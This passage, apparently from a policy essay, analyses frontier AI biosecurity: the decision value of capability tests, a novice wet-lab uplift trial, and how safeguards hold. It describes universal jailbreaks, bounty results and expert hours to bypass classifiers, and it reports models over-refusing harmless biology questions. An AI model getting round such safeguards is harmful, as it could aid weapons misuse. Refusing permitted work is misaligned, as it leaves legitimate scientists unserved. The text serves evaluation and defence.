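- Releasing with the safeguards as they are costs 1 + 80 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 33.
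- Repairing them first costs 1 + 20 + 80 × 0.1 = 29.

Without more information, the developer repairs the safeguards at a cost of 29. A perfect safeguard test would show half the time that the safeguards already work, and the developer could release at a cost of 1 + 8 = 9. The other half of the time, the developer would still repair them at a cost of 29. The average cost with the test is 19, so the test is worth 29 − 19 = 10.

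The test's whole gain comes from avoiding unnecessary repairs, so it depends on how much a repair costs. If repairs cost only 2, the developer would lose little by always making them, and the test would be worth 1. If they cost more than 48, the developer would not make them even if it knew its safeguards were weak, so the test would be worth nothing.

A safeguard test also has to be accurate enough to change what the developer does. A test that never raises a false alarm but finds weak safeguards only half the time is worth 3, compared with 10 for a perfect test. If it finds fewer than two in seven weak safeguards, it is worth nothing, because the developer would make the repair even after a clean result. Safeguard tests can therefore fail the value-of-information standard for the same reason that capability tests do, and a developer that switches to them without checking their quality may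 gain very little.

The case for testing behaviour is similar. In the payment example, the model could complete 98% of the bad transfers it attempted. If the true figure were 100%, the rate of bad payments would be about 2% higher. If the controls missed 20% of bad transfers instead of 2%, the rate would be ten times as high, and a tenfold underestimate of how often the model attempts them would have the same effect. A developer that discovered either error might restrict what the model can do without approval.

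The Singapore Consensus says current tests can't rule out either harmful capabilities or harmful behaviour. A reassuring result about a model's behaviour may therefore be no more decisive than one about its biology capabilities. A worrying result is more useful in both cases, although for capabilities it only confirms what the developer already assumes.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some support to the claim that news about safeguards can matter more than another capability test. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively worsened its assessment of non-novel chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* indicates the scale. The change in assessment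 required no new finding about the model's knowledge of biology and no clever attack on the filters, which weren't running.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the February announcement of its revised policy, describes the company's difficulty with biological tests. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It also sought slower evidence, including a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous.

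A model that could guide a novice through months of laboratory work should pass the quick tests, so once a model has passed, testers can no longer use those tests to argue that it is safe. But a model can also pass without having that ability. If many harmless models pass, the test has low specificity, and a pass is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

The Risk Report lists several reasons this gap is hard to close. Anthropic doesn't know how skilled the likely attackers are. Experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, meaning the practical skill of turning theory into working procedures. Testers have to use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks because they can't run the real ones. More questions of the same sort, even much harder ones, wouldn't settle any of this.

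Anthropic could tolerate the ambiguity for its own models. It applied ASL-3 as a precaution and found the burden reasonable. In the example, a developer doesn't need to know whether p is 30% or 90%, because any value above 1.1% leads to the same safeguards.

### Where the premises need qualifying

The conclusion that the test is worthless at 80% depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail: the prior is fixed, the result informs a single yes-or-no decision, and one developer is the only audience.

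The value of the capability test depends heavily on the choice of prior, p. With the original safeguards, the test has value only when p is between about 0.4% and 7.3%. Outside that range, the result wouldn't change the decision, because even a positive result doesn't justify safeguards when p is lower, and even a negative result doesn't justify removing them when p is higher. A developer that puts p at 5% would find the test worth about 0.22, while one that puts it at 60% would find it worth nothing, although both might make the same precautionary designation.

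So the second premise doesn't follow from the first. The designation shows that the developer thinks p is high enough to act on, but another test could still be useful. The higher the stakes, though, the lower the value of p at which another test stops being useful. If the loss from an unprotected release were 10,000 instead of 100, that would happen once p passed about 0.08%. For a possible pandemic, the argument may apply even to a developer that thinks its model is probably harmless.

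Several negative results together could lower the prior enough to make the safeguards unnecessary, even though one can't. Starting from 80%, negative results on four tests as good as the one in the example, with unrelated errors, would bring p down to about 0.17%. But only about 5% of models would test negative on all four, and the whole set of tests would be worth about 0.04. Real tests also tend to share weaknesses. If a team fails to draw out a model's ability on the first test, it will probably fail on the next three.

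The assumption that the developer makes only one decision matters more. In the version with doubtful safeguards, the developer has to decide both whether to have safeguards and whether to repair them. Suppose it can't test the safeguards and runs the old capability test instead. If the result is positive, it repairs them. If the result is negative, p falls to 36%, and releasing with the existing safeguards has an expected cost of about 16, compared with about 25 for repairing them first. The result still can't justify removing the safeguards, but it can change whether the developer repairs them. Over all outcomes, the test lowers the expected cost from 29 to 27, so it is worth 2, whereas it was worth nothing when there was only one decision.

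That is still a fifth of what the perfect safeguard test was worth. If the developer runs that safeguard test first, the capability test is again worth nothing, because a developer that knows its safeguards are weak will repair them at 36% as well as at 80%. This supports testing the safeguards first, but it does not show that capability no longer matters.

Real developers have more choices than this. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), evaluations guide decisions such as whether to add technical protections, restrict access, delay release or investigate further. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes extra warning levels because companies already make many decisions before a model clearly crosses a threshold.

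Judging a capability test only by whether it would change a company's safeguards leaves out, most importantly, its value to people outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that capability thresholds would build agreement about the risks. When a model crossed one, the company would protect its own product and use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act too. It now reports that this mostly didn't happen, partly because its "internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry. A clearer capability result would have helped that effort, even if Anthropic had kept the same safeguards.

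Suppose, in the same example, that other companies offer equally capable models without protection, and a government could prevent 90% of the same loss with rules that cost 75. The rules are worthwhile only if p is above 75/90, or 83%. At 80%, the government does nothing and has an expected loss of 80. If it sees the capability test first, a positive result raises p to 92% and it acts. Access to the test therefore lowers its expected loss to 73.7, which makes the test worth 6.3 to the government even though it is worth nothing to the developer.

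A government deciding whether to impose costly rules needs a test with high specificity, so that it can trust a positive result, whereas a developer deciding whether to drop its safeguards needs very high sensitivity, so that it can trust a negative one. If the government is sceptical and starts with p at 20%, the test in the example won't persuade it, because a positive result raises p only to 43%. The test would need a specificity of more than 95%. Quick biology tests that most new models pass are poorly suited to this.

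Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, drew a similar conclusion before the four companies changed position. In a call for proposals that closed in April 2025, it offered grants, expected to range from $200,000 to $5 million, for work on AI evaluation. It wanted capability tests that resist saturation and can "rule in (not just rule out) serious risks". It reasoned that experts disagree widely about where AI is heading, and that policies tied to capability thresholds need measurements that governments and the public can rely on. That is a good reason to fund a small number of demanding capability tests, but not to run a familiar set of biology questions on every new model.

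Cheaper tests can still show outsiders roughly how capabilities are changing. SecureBio combines several biology benchmarks into a single score, and its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a clear rise in that score across generations of models. Some newer models score below their predecessors because their developers have trained or filtered them to refuse, so the score doesn't measure ability alone. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues more broadly that publishing what current systems can and can't do significantly reduces risk, even though it may also attract more investment in AI.

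These benefits depend on somebody acting on the information. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that decision-makers may override an accurate result because of other priorities. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* criticises evaluation organisations on the same grounds, arguing that their plans all assume somebody will prevent the development or release of dangerous systems. Anthropic found that government action on AI safety had moved slowly despite rapid advances in capability. If a government would never impose rules, whatever the probability, the test's value to that government falls from 6.3 to zero.

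## Would laboratory trials settle whether the threshold was crossed?

Quick written tests left Anthropic unsure whether the threshold had been crossed, but a trial with people can directly measure how much a model helps novices with laboratory work. Researchers recruit novices, give half of them access to AI models, and count how many in each group succeed in the laboratory. If the models make no difference, the precautions of 2025 may have been unnecessary, and developers that stop measuring capability are stopping at a time when they need better measurements.

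*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind. The few earlier laboratory studies were short or involved no more than ten people.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences.

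An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to an internet group and 77 to an AI group. The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but the organisers blocked AI tools. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without their safety classifiers. The organisers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 after they came out during the trial.

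Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a common laboratory virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three form the "core sequence", which models the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models before being randomly assigned to a group. They then had a goal for each task and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols or teacher, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each came from.

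Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had registered completion as their main outcome in advance, and the difference was far from statistically significant.

Other results favoured the AI group. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, with DNA assembly the exception. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI access seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, even though it didn't help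 them finish.

### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the comparison is fragile. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

Hong and colleagues expected far more successes when they chose the trial's size, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17%, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

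Hong and colleagues got more from the data by combining all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices can do such a task alone, the best estimate is that 28% can do it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The models may therefore have lowered novices' success rate somewhat, left it unchanged or more than doubled it, but a fivefold increase is very unlikely. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI access gave at least some benefit.

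This result is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been with more successes. Hong and colleagues turned to the combined analysis after the trial because so few people had finished. The result also describes a single task, and uplift on one task doesn't directly give the uplift on a sequence of tasks. For the whole core sequence, they used their model to estimate an uplift of 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

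In its planning trial of Opus 4, Anthropic had treated uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable. The upper limits from the laboratory are all below 2.8, including the one for the raw comparison of four successes with five, which is also 2.62. This is evidence that the mid-2025 models were below the threshold. But Anthropic had based its limit on an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. The participants had 156 hours each and didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

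### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

How long the trial remains reassuring depends on why novices failed. Better models may not help much if laboratory work depends on practical skill that text can't teach, but they could help a great deal if novices failed because the models in the trial gave bad advice.

Some of the evidence suggests that practical skill was the obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

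In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It concentrates on DNA assembly, the task where the AI group had done worse. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. This is a computational problem that the models should have been able to help with.

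This step was harder than it appeared in the original analysis. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 asked for the correct ones, but only 12 produced the right DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested other pieces as well. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left only 29 with a design that could have worked, so poor laboratory technique can't explain all the failures.

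The success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), instead of 12 in 56 (21%). In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

Of the 29 people in the AI group with a workable design, 12 (41%) completed the task. If a newer model had given all 60 people in the group a workable design and the same share had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who got the design right may also have been better in the laboratory. It also doesn't measure uplift, which depends on both groups. Better advice would remove one cause of failure, but nobody can tell from the transcripts how many more people would finish the whole sequence.

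The practical barrier may be lower than it looks, though. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher, which surprised Hong and colleagues because the task was supposed to depend on skills learned from a mentor. SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so a novice's inexperience is a poor safeguard.

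Newer written tests can't settle the matter either. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan DNA assembly, the area where the mid-2025 models often failed, but it doesn't measure whether a model improves laboratory results.

### The same generation of models on a computer

Models from the same period helped novices far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices hard problems from eight sets of tests. Ten of the novices had no science or engineering background and answered written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with AI. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and most of them completed one long task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

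AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The success rate was about 3.4 times as high with AI access.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI averaged 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts.

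These results don't contradict the laboratory trial. Models were already good at questions like these and often scored higher alone than novices did with AI help, so much of the uplift may have come from people passing on a model's answer. In one long virology task, where all the participants received the key scientific paper, AI access gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of AI users showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, but this figure counts people who didn't mention a problem and doesn't measure how often safeguards fail.

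Anthropic's planning trial, which stopped at the written plan, falls between the two studies.

| Study | What participants had to do | People | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Solve biology problems on a computer | 57 | About 5% | About 17% | About 3.4 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Write a plan for acquiring a weapon | 8 to 10 per group | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |
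| Hong and colleagues | Grow human cells | 153 | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Hong and colleagues | Complete the core laboratory sequence | 153 | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The measured uplift shrinks as the work becomes more physical. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and scoring, and because the uplift ratio depends on how many people succeed without AI. In the cell-culture task, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. Still, the pattern is strong enough that a developer shouldn't treat uplift on written tasks as an estimate of uplift in a laboratory.

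### Were the precautions of 2025 unnecessary?

The trial surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and some of them lowered their estimates of the risk. Anyone who believed in mid-2025 that Opus 4 or o3 could turn an ordinary novice into a competent virologist should now think this much less likely.

The trial still doesn't show that the models were below the threshold. The definitions give no number, so readers could disagree about whether an increase of 1.4 times is "significant" help. The definitions also concern people trying to cause harm, and an average over paid volunteers may not show what the most persistent or capable of them could do with a year to practise.

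By a rough calculation, if AI access made no difference, there would be about a 25% chance that exactly four of the nine successes would be in the AI group. If access tripled the odds of success, the chance would be about 4%. A developer that initially put the probability of such a tripling at 80%, and otherwise expected no effect, should therefore lower it to about 39%. If the developer had instead put 80% on a doubling of the odds, that probability should fall only to about 63%.

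The combined analysis makes a tripling less likely than that, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit. In the earlier example, safeguards were justified whenever the probability of a dangerous capability exceeded about 1%. A developer could fully accept the trial's results, conclude that its model was probably harmless, and still have good reason to keep the safeguards.

### Nine months after release

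Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, when Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Analyzing the transcripts took another nine months. No comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model appears to have been published.

In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's leaders describes the mismatch in timing between trials and model releases as fundamental. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Money was less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place.

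Under the proposal, large trials would take place about twice a year, separately from releases. Companies would keep using quick tests between trials, and the trials would show how far those tests can be trusted. This assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after release if a trial goes badly. It would be a poor arrangement if a model's release could not be reversed or if a few months of extra risk were intolerable.

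Companies should also build and test safeguards before a trial, and decide in advance which results would require them. Good filters probably take months to develop, so a company that started only after an alarming result would have to leave a dangerous model unprotected in the meantime or withdraw it. Anthropic took a similar approach with Opus 4, preparing safeguards early.

The delay matters much less when a trial finds that an old model gives novices a lot of help, because a more capable successor with the same access and tools probably will too. If the trial finds little help, the successor may not have the same weaknesses, and some already seem to be gone, judging by the transcripts. A late trial can therefore justify stricter treatment of current models, but rarely more lenient treatment.

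### A trial that could change a safeguard

The account METR published gives 15 percentage points as an example of larger uplift in a future trial. If 6.6% of the internet group finished, as in the last trial, about 22% of the AI group would finish. By a standard approximation, a trial as large as the last one would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A trial result like that would give a company reason to fix filters it had considered good enough, and a government grounds for industry-wide rules.

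Relaxing a safeguard would take a much larger trial. Suppose a company would relax one only if the trial showed that AI raised the success rate by less than half. If AI had no effect and 6.6% of people finished without it, the trial would need more than 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing this. If 30% finished without AI, about 175 per group would be enough. Researchers could bring the rate without AI closer to 30% by giving participants more time or choosing easier tasks, but they would need to show that success at those tasks was still evidence of the ability to make weapons.

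The trial would also have to use the model that the company wanted to release, or a stronger one, with its safeguards off and good tools attached. Its participants should know how to use a model well. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models identify what was going wrong. The results would also have to arrive while people were still using the model, with its tools largely unchanged. That is very hard for a flagship model that its developer replaces within months, but more realistic for a cheaper model that stays in use for longer.

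Even a large and fast trial of novices would not settle whether a model had crossed the higher thresholds, because several of them concern helping experts or state programmes with novel weapons. Expert teams are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research needs closer oversight. The account published by METR recommends starting pilot studies of expert uplift now, since the methods will take several attempts to get right.

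## How are safeguards tested, and how well do they hold?

A model's capability is a poor guide to how well its developer has protected it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on hazardous chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has also found that scores on capability benchmarks account for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resist attack, according to Davies's talk on the institute's work, *State of Jailbreaks*.

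Developers therefore have to test the protections directly, and each kind needs its own measure.

| Protection | How it works | What testers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model itself declines | Share of harmful requests it refuses, and share of legitimate ones |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs screen what users send and what the model writes | The same two shares, plus the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak |
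| Account monitoring | The company looks for suspicious users and bans them | Share of misusers it catches, false alarms, time to a ban |
| Rapid repair | The company finds new jailbreaks and closes them | Time from discovery to repair |
| Verified access | Vetted researchers face fewer restrictions | How often the vetting admits the wrong people |
| Weight security | Controls stop thieves from copying the model | The skill, money and time a theft would take |

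A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's protections. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests.

### Trained refusal

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's trained refusals separately from its other protections. It used difficult prompts written by red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) with PhDs relevant to biosafety. The model responded safely to 87.9% of these prompts and to 96.9% of a second set, which resembled the riskier part of real traffic. OpenAI relied on the other protections to catch the rest.

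Outsiders usually can't tell the layers apart, because they see only whether the product answered. SecureBio's benchmark *BioTIER* measures the layers' combined behaviour with 542 prompts in three tiers. The highest tier has 249 prompts on narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern risky research that SecureBio thinks verified scientists should be able to discuss. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many are close to the boundary, and a model should answer all of them. SecureBio ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models, without trying to jailbreak them.

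Refusal rates on the 398 risky prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also varied among models from the same company. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released without ASL-3 protections, refused 28.1%.

Even a very high average refusal rate can hide a large gap. For the four models that refused most often, 42–45% of the prompts they wrongly answered were on a single topic. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that topic, which SecureBio has not named. An attacker who needed help only with that topic would rarely have been refused.

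A model that refuses more of the risky prompts can also refuse more of the legitimate ones. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistaken refusals were mostly on questions close to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

These scores can change after release. SecureBio repeated the test on four models in July 2026 and began running it regularly that autumn. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives the first results from the regular runs, shown in the last two rows here.

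| Model | Period in 2026 | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | Same |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | Same |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | Same |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | Rose slightly |
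| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 to November 5 | About 99%, little change | 37.3% → 56.7% |

SecureBio attributes the changes in Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 to the filters around the models, because the number of blocks by the companies' systems changed. Anthropic said in November that it had been reducing false positives. A developer can improve or weaken its protections within weeks without releasing a new model, so a test at launch soon goes out of date.

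BioTIER is a limited measure of risk. Its graders record whether a model gave the requested content, but not whether the answer was correct or useful. Even if one company's model scores well, a person can use another company's. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, although a weaker model's answers may be less useful to an attacker.

### Why the block rate misleads

BioTIER asks one question at a time, but Anthropic and OpenAI both expect that someone making a biological weapon would need a model's help repeatedly, over weeks or months. Suppose a project needs 20 harmful exchanges and the safeguards block each one 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting all 20 through at the first attempt is

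0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

which is zero for any practical purpose.

That figure is far too reassuring, partly because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, they would need an average of 200 attempts to get 20 answers. That is tedious but possible, unless the company notices the roughly 180 refusals.

The bigger mistake is to assume the failures are independent. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can get all 20 answers the same way. If one attacker in 1,000 has such a jailbreak, about one in 1,000 can complete the project, which is 10¹⁷ times the original estimate. The 90% block rate that everyone else faces has almost no effect on this result. The risk depends mainly on how much effort or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak or get one from somebody else.

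### Hours to a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's classifiers are language models trained to recognise forbidden content. The company writes a list of what is and isn't allowed, which it calls a constitution, and uses another model to generate training examples from it. In the original design, one classifier checked the user's request, and another read the reply as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

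*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first large test. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to an unprotected model's.

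The prototype refused many more legitimate requests than later versions did. An improved version, which covered chemical weapons, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they don't show how well the improved version would have resisted such attacks.

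Attackers did better in later rounds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares several generations of the system using eight forbidden questions. It classes a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
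|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None at a level of detail similar to an unprotected model |

The improvement from 27 hours to 100 is uncertain because it compares four discoveries with one and relies on hours the testers reported themselves. The difference in high-risk jailbreaks is also uncertain. If the single classifier were no better than the old pair, testers would find about four high-risk jailbreaks in 226,000 queries on average, and would find two or fewer about a fifth of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also seem to use a stricter standard for the last system in the table, requiring "similar" detail instead of half.

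Test results depend heavily on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for that last system, but expert red teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got Anthropic's final version to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. It flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, and its classifiers cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the single classifier. If testers had been finding one universal jailbreak per 570 hours of work on average (roughly 14 weeks full-time for one person), they would have had about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The result is good evidence that these testers would have needed at least several hundred hours to find one. It doesn't show that a universal jailbreak is practically impossible to find, or that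 more skilled attackers would need as long.

A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of very hard science questions, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Novices can't easily tell which answers are wrong, so a jailbreak that damages the model this much is less useful to them. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that does less damage.

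The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together two years of outside testing. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. However, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from 10 minutes to 7 hours according to Davies.

Seven hours is still only a day's work for an expert. It is also much less than the 27 or 100 hours in Anthropic's tests, but the teams differed in skill, target and definition of success, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. Such figures are more useful for comparing successive versions that the same team has tested.

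Progress on safeguards against biological misuse does not necessarily extend to other dangers. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the improvement has been uneven. Davies puts the time needed to get past safeguards at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards, not to greater intelligence in the models.

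### The tests of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI monitors ChatGPT agent in two stages. A fast classifier flags biology-related content, then a slower reasoning model checks whether the flagged content is dangerous. In testing, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related content. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a hard test set that included examples an earlier version had missed.

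Several groups then attacked the product before its release. Sixteen red teamers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed each problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the system and found three weaknesses that defeated some layers but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on one kind of monitoring, which could be a single point of failure.

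The UK AI Security Institute had the most success, finding seven universal attacks over four rounds that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Its testers could read OpenAI's content policy and the monitor's reasoning, which made weaknesses easier to find than for an ordinary attacker. OpenAI patched all seven, but the institute had not tested the updated system by launch. OpenAI could therefore show that it had fixed the known weaknesses, but not how long it would take to find a new one.

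OpenAI also checked whether the protected product helped novices. People with scientific backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on biological threats, one with the agent and one without. Average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on one topic, and 36.9% and 37.8% on the other. The study was large enough to detect a big effect and found none, but it could have missed a smaller one. An hour is also much shorter than the weeks or months of persistent use that most worried OpenAI.

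### Account monitoring and false alarms

If a million conversations include one genuine attempt at misuse, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will flag about 1,000 innocent conversations. Even if it also catches the misuse attempt, only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct.

The proportion of a monitor's alarms that are correct depends on how common misuse is as well as on the quality of the monitor. In OpenAI's test, 64.7% of the content the reasoning model flagged was dangerous, but the test set contained many dangerous examples. The figure would probably be much lower in ordinary traffic, where such content is rare.

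Companies can tolerate false alarms when the only consequence is a blocked reply. Banning a user or calling the police requires better evidence, such as repeated alarms. If each conversation had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, an innocent user with 20 conversations would have about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering three or more. But false alarms aren't independent, and some innocent users trigger them repeatedly. For example, a virologist whose normal work resembles the forbidden topics may trigger the monitor every week, so human experts still have to read the conversations.

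A low false-alarm rate across all traffic can also hide how badly a filter affects biologists. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 concerns sensitive but legitimate biology, and the filter blocks half of those and nothing else. It would block only 0.05% of traffic, matching the flag rate of Anthropic's final classifier, but the product would be nearly useless for that kind of work. BioTIER's harmless prompts focus on this area, which helps explain how Opus 5.5 could refuse 63% of them in late October.

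OpenAI tested its enforcement system during the red teaming by sending two days of the attackers' traffic through its automated and human review. Every active attacker reached the high-risk queue and lost their account. This shows that the process works against people who attack intensively, but the test didn't measure whether OpenAI would notice someone who asked one careful question a day, or how many innocent users it would ban.

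There is some evidence from real use. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had evaded some of its controls and used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned their accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company had found about 35 separate research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity.

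The cases show that monitoring can find worrying activity that other layers have let through, but not how much it misses. The 35 efforts Anthropic found could be 90% of the total, with about 4 missed, or 10%, with 315 missed.

The cases also don't show that Anthropic stopped a weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company could not "assert that [the users] intended harm" or demonstrate that anyone would use the capability for a real weapon. The research may have been legitimate. The users were also trained scientists, so the cases provide little evidence about the novices in the lower biological thresholds.

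### Rapid repair and verified access

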